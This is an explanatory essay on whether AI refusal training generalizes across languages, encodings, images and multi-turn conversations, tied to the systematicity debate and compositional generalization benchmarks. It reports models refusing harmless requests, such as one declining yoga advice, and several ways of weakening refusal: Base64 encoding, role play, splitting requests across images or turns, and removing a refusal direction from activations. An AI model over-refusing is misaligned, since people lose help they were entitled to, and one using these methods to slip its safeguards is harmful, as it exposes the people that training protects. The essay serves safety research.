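# Does refusal generalize compositionally across input formats and modalities?

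## How models are trained to refuse, and where refusal stops

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Companies turn these models into chat assistants and train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. Most of the training examples for this are in plain text. Assistants often refuse less when users make the same request in another language, an encoding, a picture, or a setting where the model operates software tools. In these formats, they also sometimes refuse regardless of what the request says, including when it is harmless.

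Refusal works well in its familiar form. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76 percent of single harmful requests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 also had high rates of harmless responses, and that it had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models.

Changing the form of a harmful request can make models much less likely to refuse it. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Gatys and Palaskar (2026) built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests about images. The requests in each pair differed only in whether they called for an answer in words or for a point or box marking something in the image. Across five models, the average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for requests that called for a point or box, depending on the type of harm.

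### Pretraining and refusal training

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an open model with 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens of web pages, source code, mathematics, academic and legal writing, and material in eleven languages besides English. Developers don't have to teach most of the resulting skills individually. If translations or encoded strings occur often enough in the data, a large network can learn to handle them.

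A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers usually combine several methods to do this.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a comparison of post-training methods, describes as pure imitation. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and other requests with helpful answers, then adjust the model's parameters to make those replies more probable. Some developers add written reasoning before the reply. For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI attached the relevant safety policy to each request and recorded a reasoning model's reasoning and answer. It then trained on the request and that record with the policy text removed, so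 the trained model has to recall the policy without being shown it.

Preference training uses two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. It can also correct excess caution. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, each harmless request yielded a pair in which a helpful answer was marked as better than an unnecessary refusal. Most harmful requests yielded no pair because the fine-tuned model never complied with them, so there was no bad answer to mark as worse.

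In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more frequent. Under classic refusal training the rating depends on whether the model refused when it should have. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the weakness of this approach from inside OpenAI. It treats every request as either safe or unsafe, and the resulting boundary is sensitive to wording: o3 answered a neutrally phrased technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material in full, yet refused a more openly suspicious request for the same information. For GPT-5 the company changed the reward to

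r = h × s,

where s rates the safety of the reply from 0 to 1 and h its helpfulness on the same scale. A clearly unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is, while a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives can still score well. This moves the judgement from the request to the output, which might make the form of the request matter less. The published evaluation does not settle that, since it sorts about 9,000 prompts by the user's apparent intent rather than by input format (the form in which a request arrives).

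The safety data are tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. Nemotron 3 Ultra's supervised stage used about 135,000 safety examples: 45,000 in English and 15,000 in each of German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. The examples in the six other languages add hardly any new requests, because they are machine translations of the English ones, which NVIDIA checked by translating them back. Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese appear in the pretraining corpus but not in this safety set. Safety data can also be a tiny part of the fine-tuning mix. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,000 safety examples in a mix that also holds 4.4 million examples of competition mathematics and several million of general chat.

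Safety training sets are small partly because their examples take more work to produce. Pretraining text already exists on the web, whereas a safety example needs a harmful request, a policy decision and a checked reply. Adding refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that the same instruction tuning that made attacks less successful also increased over-refusal. A small safety set can still produce firm refusals on requests that resemble its examples, but it can't cover many of the forms a request might take.

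### How an image reaches a language model

A modality is the kind of signal that carries a request: text, image, video or sound. A language model that can process images usually has three parts. A pretrained vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A much smaller projection converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for its tokens. The language model itself, called the backbone, then processes them. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projection is a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single "visual token". *A failure of Imagination* (2026) states that in the preceding generation of Qwen models, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding, or input vector, of any other token.

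The order of training matters for refusal. Qwen Team first trained the projection alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge and text recognition, with the other two parts frozen, and then trained all three together. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a version in which the backbone has already learned to follow instructions before the encoder is attached. Such a backbone may already refuse harmful text. It may also refuse harmful images if the projection delivers their content in a form the backbone treats like words.

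D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, hold that multimodal models typically get their safety from the backbone. Unsafe images and videos are harder to collect than unsafe sentences, so developers do little dedicated safety training on them. Nothing guarantees that the backbone's refusals will transfer to these inputs. A projection can be good enough for the model to describe a picture and still map it to a representation that does not trigger a refusal.

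Some newer models are natively multimodal, which *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) defines as learning visual tokens and language within one shared framework, rather than starting from a finished language model. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six joined and four natively multimodal models. They found that refusal depended mainly on the written query in both groups, although natively multimodal models might be expected to connect refusal with pictures more directly. In one condition the query was neutral, so any harm had to come from the image. The models refused between 10 and 93 percent of the time when the image was a harmful picture, and between 62 and 100 percent when it showed the harmful request as written words. All ten models refused the written version more often. Some of that difference may be unrelated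 to safety training, because a picture often conveys an intention less definitely than a sentence does.

### The 2023 diagnosis

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early and influential account of why refusal fails, proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these objectives conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction the model was trained to follow. The second is mismatched generalization, which occurs when a model's abilities extend to an input but its safety training does not. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can handle some inputs well even though its safety training included no examples of refusing them.

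Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can both lead a model to answer when it should refuse, but they call for different remedies. When objectives compete, safety training applies to the input but other objectives outweigh it, whereas under mismatched generalization the safety training may not apply to the input at all.

Wei and colleagues' evidence included requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Out of 32 harmful requests taken from developers' own safety tests, GPT-4 answered one in plain English and eleven in the main encoded condition, which changed the form of both the request and the reply. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one in that condition, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear, largely because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4's greater ability therefore made it more vulnerable in this condition. When only the request was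 encoded, GPT-4 answered three of the 32. The difference between one and three is weak evidence that input format alone has an effect.

They also observed that Claude v1.3 seemed to have been trained against harmful role play. None of the role-play attacks worked on it, though other approaches did. It also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play form, so it had apparently learned to refuse the form. A refusal rate on harmful requests therefore means little without the rate on matched harmless requests in the same format. The difference between the two rates, the harm gap, is the better measure.

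Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. Competing objectives arise from what the training rewards. The reward-based training behind models such as GPT-4 included terms that kept the model close to its pretrained behaviour, and a larger model trained on the same objective faces the same trade-off. Mismatched generalization can also persist, because more data and parameters do not guarantee that safety generalizes as widely as ability. Each new skill, such as reading another encoding, opens another class of inputs, and skills combine, so the number of forms to defend grows faster than the number of skills. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument leaves open whether safety training that broadens as models grow could keep up. Their evidence was also indirect, because the developers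 of GPT-4 and Claude had not published their training data.

One of their suggestions for addressing competing objectives was to incorporate human values from pretraining onwards. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests a similar idea by adding safety data between pretraining and post-training. The models kept much of their resistance to attacks even after fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples. This is good evidence that early safety training lasts through further training, but it doesn't show whether refusal extends to new formats. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of current models, found that safety training raises refusal on the scenarios it targets but still fails to generalize beyond the distributions in the training data. Its statistics compare categories of test, so they are only indirect evidence about input formats.

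### Directions inside the model

All of this concerns behaviour from the outside. With open models, researchers can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. For each token the model maintains a vector known as the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, and every layer adds to it twice:

x̃ = x + Attention(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃).

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's vector separately. Since the layers all add to the same running sum, researchers often search that sum for directions in vector space that correspond to concepts.

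A linear probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers fit to a model's activations to predict some property of the input or the reply. If it succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it, and the probe may have learned something other than the intended property. Li and colleagues point out that a probe trained to tell harmful from safe content may learn topics such as weapons instead of the safety mechanism, so they labelled their examples by whether the model had refused.

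A still simpler tool is the difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations in each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

The vector r runs from the model's average activation on harmless requests to its average activation on harmful ones. To change the model's behaviour, steering adds or removes this direction while the model runs. Adding it to an activation x gives x′ = x + r. Removing it gives x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one, and leaves the activation with no component along r. Unlike a probe, steering tests whether the direction has a causal effect on behaviour.

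In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For every layer and several token positions after the instruction, they subtracted a model's mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from its mean activation on 128 harmful ones. They then kept the one vector that controlled refusal best on separate validation examples. Removing this vector throughout the network sharply reduced refusal on 100 new harmful instructions. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. A single direction therefore largely mediated refusal in these models, although *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since found distinct directions for different categories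 of refusal.

The experiment has two limits that matter for other formats. First, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so the vector could reflect the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture. Second, *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, notes that the demonstration was in English. The vector might respond just as well to a harmful request in Korean, in an encoding or in a photograph, or it might depend on features that harmful requests happen to share in the training data but lose in other languages or formats.

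## The systematicity debate and the tests that came from it

The question of whether a network that has learned some parts can also handle them in new combinations began as a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. The classical view held that thinking is computation on symbols, roughly as in a digital computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) with an argument that researchers still cite when they test neural networks.

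### The 1988 argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument begins with the claim that thought is systematic, meaning that whoever can handle some combinations of parts can handle the other combinations of the same parts. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorized an enormous phrase book might know the first sentence and not the second, but nobody knows their native language this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim from language to thought, on the usual assumption that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They also apply it to reasoning, since a person who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". They were prepared to bet that it holds for animals too, so that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn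 to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

An older argument appealed to productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could deny that people have this ability, because nobody ever understands more than a finite number. Systematicity is harder to deny because it concerns short, ordinary sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn next argue that systematicity requires structured representations. If the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John share their parts and differ only in arrangement, a mind that can form one can form the other. The parts must also keep roughly the same meaning wherever they occur, which is the principle of compositionality. Idioms violate this principle, so knowing the ordinary meanings of "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand that "the man kicked the bucket" means he died. The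 case for structured representations is an inference to the best explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn write that no other explanation seems to be available, so a convincing alternative would undermine their argument.

The last step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns networks in which a node (a unit or a group of units) stands for a whole thought. The label that researchers give a node has no effect on what it does. A designer can connect the node for "P and Q" to the node for "P", which produces the right inference, but nothing then requires the node for "P and Q and R" to have a similar connection. The designer could add every missing connection by hand, but then the designer's policy would explain the systematicity, rather than the architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore demand a mechanism that produces only systematic minds, and the only one they know of is a symbol system.

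A network can implement a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do. In that case, they argue, the network describes the hardware, and the symbol system remains the theory of the mind. *Systematicity redux* restates the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system, it is not an alternative to symbolic theories.

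### Can a network be systematic, and must it be?

Paul Smolensky answered that networks can represent parts and their arrangement without containing symbols. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), described a general method, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of roles, such as lover and beloved, and fillers for those roles, such as John and the girl. Each role and each filler is a vector. The whole structure is the sum

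s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …,

where f ⊗ r multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. Swapping John and the girl gives a different sum, so the network can tell the two thoughts apart. As long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, simple linear operations recover each filler exactly. Every unit may take part in representing every constituent, so no unit or group of units is the symbol for John. Related sums, with one vector per part, reappear in recent theorems about when networks generalize.

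Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a formal flaw in the 1988 argument. The argument starts from networks in which one unit stands for one concept and extends its conclusion to all networks, including those that implement a symbol system. Both sides accept that such implementations can handle structure, so the conclusion is false. Chalmers attributed the error to neglecting distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern over many units. If each concept has one fixed unit, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same units, whereas a distributed pattern for John can vary with John's place in the sentence.

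He also built an example with two networks. The first learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John", along with their grammatical structure, into patterns over 13 units. The second learned from 75 pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive. Chalmers then tested it on 50 active sentences it had not been trained on, and all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. The reverse transformation worked equally well. The second network never unpacked a sentence into its words, which a classical program would have to do.

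The experiment's vocabulary allowed only 125 sentences of each type. The first network learned to encode all of them, including the sentences later used to test the second network, which trained on 60 percent of them. Chalmers presented the experiment as proof that such a network can exist, which requires only one working example, and not as a model of how people learn.

By then, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had changed their demand. In a 1990 reply to Smolensky, which Chalmers quotes, they wrote that a theory of the mind must explain why systematicity is necessary, not just show that a network can have it. They argued that the same architecture that allows a systematic network also allows one that can represent "a loves b" only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers replied that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show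 that human systematicity is an accident. He thought the relevant question was whether a system would still become systematic if it developed in a different environment. A complete theory would therefore need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain how development reliably produces it. He said connectionists had done only the first.

Philosophers did not settle the debate. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models that supposedly met the challenge, but adds that it had generally been unclear whether they did. For artificial networks, however, experiments can investigate the missing half of Chalmers's theory, which is what training data and methods reliably make a network systematic.

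### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Tests of compositional generalization, meaning correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that were each seen in training, share a basic design. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, write it as three conditions on the primitives P, the rules R for combining them, and the combinations C:

C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train.

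Every combination in the test is new, but every part and rule in it appeared in training. A model that fails has therefore failed to recombine them.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). The task is to translate simple English commands into sequences of actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. A small grammar generates about 20,000 commands, which researchers can divide between training and test in several ways. Lake and Baroni trained many recurrent networks, then the standard type for language, and found that the best scores differed greatly depending on how the commands were divided.

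| Split | In training | In the test | Best score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80 percent of commands | The rest | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| Turn left | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" within longer commands | 90.3% |
| Jump | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" within longer commands | 1.2% |

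The last two splits look alike, but their training data differ in one respect. LTURN still occurs in many training outputs, because "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK. JUMP occurs only as the translation of the single word "jump", so the networks had never produced it next to any other action. A person who understood "walk twice" and had just learned "jump" would have no trouble with "jump twice".

COGS, by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen (2020), tests whether networks can translate ordinary English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that represent who did what to whom. Some test sentences use a word in a grammatical role it never had in training. For example, "hedgehog" may appear in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and then appear in the test as an object. Other test sentences nest phrases more deeply than any in training. Kim and Linzen's networks scored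 96 to 99 percent on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16 to 35 percent on the kinds held out of training.

CFQ, by Daniel Keysers and colleagues (2020), asks a model to translate questions about films and people into database queries. It controls how much combinations of rules differ between training and test, rather than holding out a particular word. *-CFQ, by Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), describes the method. Every question comes with a record of the rules that generated it. An algorithm splits the questions so that individual rules are about equally common in training and test, while combinations of rules differ as much as possible. The difference in combinations, called compound divergence, is 0 when the two distributions match and approaches 1 as they cease to overlap. With around 100,000 training examples, a Transformer's accuracy fell from over 98 percent at a divergence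 of 0 to under 20 percent at 0.7.

To test whether more data would close this gap, Tsarkov and colleagues trained Transformers of fixed size on up to nearly 900,000 examples. Even with the largest training set, a moderate divergence of 0.2 produced about ten times as many errors as a random split. More data kept helping at high divergence after it had nearly stopped helping on random splits, so the experiment does not show where the improvement would end. In separate experiments that enlarged the question grammar, rules that created new sentence structures raised error rates more than rules that added vocabulary.

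Larger pretrained models now do far better on some of these tests. Fu and Liu used standard supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models from 2024. The models averaged 81 and 79 percent on CFQ's three high-divergence splits, and scored 81 and 82 percent on COGS. But on SCAN's length split they scored 12 and 18 percent, no better than the best small recurrent network in 2018.

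### Five properties in place of one

A single score for compositionality can hide different failures. In *Compositionality Decomposed* (2020), Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues split compositionality into five properties and tested each on the same artificial task, in which a model applies functions such as "reverse" and "swap the first and last letters" to strings of letters.

| Property tested | What it means | Example |
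|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Known parts work in combinations absent from training | A model that has met "reverse" and "swap" only with other functions applies them together |
| Productivity | Ability extends to inputs longer than any in training | After training on short chains of functions, a model applies a longer chain |
| Substitutivity | Replacing a part by one with the same meaning leaves the output unchanged | An invented synonym for "swap" gives the same result as "swap" |
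| Localism | The meaning of a part does not depend on what surrounds it | Reversing a swapped string in one go gives the same result as doing the swap first and then reversing its output |
| Overgeneralization | A model applies a rule even where the data contain an exception | A child says "goed" instead of "went" |

Overgeneralization errors such as "goed" are evidence that a learner has acquired a rule, because a learner that had only memorized examples would never make them. Hupkes and colleagues tested for this by putting exceptions into the training data and checking whether networks first applied the general rule to them and learned the exceptions later.

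Their Transformer got 92 percent right on an ordinary test, but 72 percent on the systematicity test and 50 percent on the productivity test. For substitutivity, they compared synonym pairs in which both words had appeared in the same variety of contexts with pairs in which one word had appeared only in very simple inputs. Networks treated the words in the first kind of pair more alike, so they needed training examples that used the new word in varied contexts. Localism is less clearly desirable, since natural languages contain idioms and other expressions whose meaning depends on context.

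### Learning to be systematic

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023, in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*. Meta-learning trains a network on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. They trained a Transformer on a long series of invented languages, each with a random grammar that gave meanings to nonsense words. One word might stand for a red circle, and another might mean "three times". The meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. The network had to interpret new instructions in each language after seeing a few worked examples.

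Lake and Baroni gave people the same kind of puzzle. People answered about 81 percent of new instructions systematically, and the network answered about 82 percent systematically. The network also made some typically human mistakes, partly because its training included similar ones. When adapted to SCAN, the method reduced errors on the jump split to below 1 percent, but it got everything wrong on the length split.

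One objection is that the training supplied the systematicity, because every practice language followed compositional rules and the network had rehearsed the behaviour thousands of times. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that makes minds systematic, but here much of the systematicity comes from the researchers' choice of practice languages. A defender can reply that children also grow up among compositional languages, and that Chalmers had said an account of development was missing. Both points are fair. The result refutes the claim that a standard network cannot behave systematically without built-in symbols, but it does not show that systematicity would emerge from less carefully chosen training. The network's failure on longer sequences suggests that it acquired the kinds of recombination it had practised rather than a fully general ability.

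### Where matters stand in 2026

Recent work has cast doubt on some of the apparent successes. A model's pretraining data may already contain the supposedly new combinations, a problem that Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. They also object that a correct output does not show whether the model found the rule. They propose instead showing a model every example in a small dataset and asking for a program that reproduces the dataset.

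In Xu and colleagues' task, each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a four-by-four grid. A compact program has one rule per letter value, while a non-compositional one lists all 16 examples. Programs were scored from 0 for the full list to 100 for the compact rules, with a penalty for errors. The task had four versions with the same compositional structure. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 96 when each letter controlled a row, 57 for a square block, 27 for a column and less than 1 for four random cells. In the random version, its programs were nearly always correct, but their average size was 318 on a measure where the full list counts as 320 and the compact rules as 40. An ordinary test of outputs on these examples would have given the model almost full marks, because it doesn't check whether correct answers come from compositional rules. Newer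 models may do better.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found another way that tests can overstate a model's ability. They trained models to apply sequences of functions and tested them on new sequences, but different sequences can amount to the same overall function. For example, if the most common letter in a string is a vowel, removing the consonants and then picking the most common letter gives the same result as doing the two steps in the opposite order. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and measure it as the share of test sequences that have an equivalent in training. When they reduced that share to zero, the accuracy of models trained only on final answers fell to nearly zero. Those models had apparently succeeded by recognizing overall functions they had already learned in training.

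Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences as equivalent if their outputs agreed on as little as 1 percent of inputs, so the zero-overlap test removes even slight resemblances. Most of the experiments used small three-layer networks, but the effect also appeared in a larger pretrained model. Llama 3 8B improved markedly at predicting the output of programs in a coding benchmark when its fine-tuning data included equivalent compositions.

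Their other factor, module coverage, is how well the training data show each function in the positions and pairings where the test will use it. For sequences of k functions, they measure the mismatch in positions as

D_pos = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)),

where Tⱼ is the function in position j, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when each function is equally common in each position in training and test. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, including for models that also trained on the intermediate steps. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since their training and test sets differed in coverage as well as in the combinations they held out. Other researchers have proved theorems about how much coverage is enough.

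Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that the usual tests also set too easy a type of task. A SCAN command names the actions and their order, so a model only has to carry out a combination that the input already describes. In their task, TranSGrid, a model sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. The moves shift rows and columns, swap neighbouring ones or rotate small blocks, and a later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one.

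The largest of Qi and colleagues' seven Transformers solved 79.6 percent of an ordinary held-out test, 55.3 percent of TranSGrid and 15.8 percent of its hardest part. Most problems in the hardest part need longer solutions than any in training, but length explains only some of the drop. The model solved 54 percent of problems with reference solutions of five to eight moves, which is well within the training range. When Qi and colleagues limited the interactions between moves, or gave the model all but the last move, scores returned to roughly the level of the ordinary test. The models had at most 88 million parameters and were trained only on this task, so the results are better evidence of what the tests measure than of what the largest current models can do.

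Changing the training method has brought modest gains. Supervised fine-tuning works token by token, whereas composition is a property of the whole answer. Fu and Liu therefore continued training their fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning. For each input the model wrote eight answers, and each answer i received an advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Answers with a positive advantage became more probable. With a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for any other, Llama's score rose from 12 to 18 percent on SCAN's length split, and from 81 to 84 percent on COGS. Extra credit for the right parts and the right pattern raised the length score to 23 percent but made little difference overall.

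Fu and Liu found that the supervised models often defaulted to combinations that were common in training, and that models trained with reinforcement learning did this less. But reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer. When they counted a success on any of several attempts, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to have made the models choose correct combinations they could already produce.

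A more radical approach moves composition outside the network. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study harnesses, the software around a language model that manages its inputs and tools. In their preferred design, the model writes a program that divides a long input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the results. Each copy then receives a short, familiar problem even when the whole task is new. After reinforcement learning on short tasks only, the system generalized to tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the harness improved less. Strategies learned in one subject area also carried over to others with a similar structure, such as from classifying questions to detecting spam.

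This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn recommended, since a program with explicit parts does the combining. But a neural network writes the program, and it had to learn from training how to divide the work. On tasks with no clear solution in code, success also depended on the copies handling their pieces reliably.

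## What compositional refusal would mean and how to measure it

SCAN works as a test because its designers know the parts of every command and can choose which combinations to hold out. A request to a chat assistant can also be split into its content (what the user wants) and its input format.

### A grid of contents and formats

Requests can be arranged in a grid with a row for each content and a column for each format. Each cell is a request a model might receive, and the correct verdict is either to refuse or to comply. This small grid has two contents on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless, in four formats.

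| Content | Plain English | Korean | English words in an image | Korean words in an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a fraudulent insurance claim | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| How insurers detect fraudulent claims | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |

Compositional refusal would mean correctly deciding whether to refuse requests in the cells that refusal training left empty, most of which lie outside the plain English column. This involves several requirements, and a model could meet one without meeting the others.

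One demand is substitutivity: the verdict should stay the same when only the format changes. Let R(c, f) be 1 if the model refuses content c in format f, and 0 if it answers. Substitutivity requires

R(c, f) = R(c, f′)

for every content and every pair of formats, so each row of the grid must be uniform. A model that refuses everything satisfies this, and so does a model that answers everything. Correct refusal requires more, namely R(c, f) = H(c), where H(c) is 1 for harmful contents and 0 for harmless ones.

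The model must also correctly decide whether to refuse when familiar formats are combined. For example, it might have learned to refuse harmful requests in Korean and harmful requests written in images without ever having seen Korean text in an image. Models often handle combined formats worse than single ones. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that all eleven models tested had lower average safety scores when given sound, pictures and text together than when given only one modality.

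The remaining requirement is that the model refuse requests whose parts, such as a sentence and a picture, are harmless separately but harmful together. To do this, the model has to judge the request as a whole.

### Where the comparison with SCAN breaks down

A SCAN command can require a sequence of 48 actions, and a network that has misunderstood the command will almost never produce the right sequence by luck. Refusal has only two outcomes, so guessing is right half the time, and a model that refuses anything unusual will be right about every harmful request in an unusual format. Xu and colleagues' objection to judging compositionality by outputs is therefore stronger for refusal, because a single yes or no is little evidence of how the model reached it.

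Refusal also differs from SCAN in that changing a request's format should not change whether the model refuses. In SCAN every word affects the answer, so "jump" and "jump twice" must produce different actions. For refusal, the model has to work out what is being asked and then ignore the format. Recombination matters mainly for the first step, since a model can only understand Korean words in an image if it can both read text in images and understand Korean.

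Pretraining has usually taught the model to do this already. Lake and Baroni's networks learned only from SCAN's training set, so "jump twice" was certainly new to them. Mismatched generalization can look different from a failure on SCAN because the model may understand the request and answer it. When developers do not publish their safety data, outside researchers cannot tell which cells of the grid it left empty.

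Two versions of a request may also differ slightly in meaning. Hupkes and colleagues could give their artificial language an exact synonym, but a translation can lose a nuance, and a generated picture can leave out an object. Pan and colleagues therefore checked every generated picture and video against the original request. They also asked each model to describe what it had received, and scored only the inputs it had understood:

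conditional harm rate = (harmful replies to understood inputs) / (understood inputs).

Without this condition, a model that cannot read a format will appear safe in it.

### Structural safety generalization

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) proposes a definition close to substitutivity. It groups inputs with the same meaning into classes. An English instruction and its Welsh translation belong to the same class, as do a text and a picture of that text, and a long message and the same message split over several turns. A system has strong structural safety generalization if a safe response to one member of a class guarantees a safe response to every other member.

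To make this precise, they pair each input in one set with exactly one input in another. The two inputs must have the same meaning and be equally harmful. A system is safe across the pairing if, for every pair x and y,

safe response to x ⇒ safe response to y,

and the same holds in the other direction. Solving the whole problem would mean achieving this for every reasonable pairing, including all translations, modalities and ways of dividing up a conversation. The condition is an if-then statement, so a system that never responds safely also satisfies it. Like substitutivity, it requires consistency, and correctness needs a separate test.

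The definition is narrower than mismatched generalization, which also includes requests on subjects that the safety data missed. Broomfield and colleagues narrow it further in a weak version meant to be easier to study. In this version, people must also be able to explain the failures, which must occur in several models and for many harmful goals.

They then tested models from 2024 on matched single-message and multi-turn versions of harmful requests. Spreading a request over several turns hardly changed the average success rate, which was 24.1 percent, compared with 21.0 percent in a single message. But the requests that succeeded were often different. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent of successful attempts worked only over several turns, and 8.3 percent worked only in a single message.

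Images produced larger differences, and the order of formats from safest to least safe differed between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded harmfully to about 1 percent of requests in plain text and 25 percent when the key words were split across several images. Gemini 1.5 Flash responded harmfully to 3 percent in plain text, 72 percent with one kind of single image, and 30 percent with several images.

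Some scores were low because the models failed to understand the requests. They understood 44.8 percent of requests in Welsh or Tamil when these were given as text, but 2.8 percent when they were given in images. The scoring system gave a zero for both refusals and failures to understand, so the low number of harmful replies to these images is not evidence that refusal generalized.

Chance may also account for some of the disagreement between formats, because Broomfield and colleagues ran their image experiments with a setting that makes replies vary from run to run. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) controlled for chance when it compared five forms of each request. No rewording changed the average rate of unsafe replies much, but different requests failed under different forms. The number that failed in at least one form was 1.3 to 2.2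 times the number that failed in the standard form. Five attempts give more chances to fail than one, so the researchers also sent the standard form five times, with random variation set to its minimum. The safety verdict never changed, which means the extra failures came from the wording.

Harmless requests show the same pattern. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports that the rate of false refusals was highest for paraphrases that looked risky, but that the model was most inconsistent on safe paraphrases that closely resembled ones it had accepted. In both studies, researchers compared verdicts request by request and found disagreements that an average had hidden.

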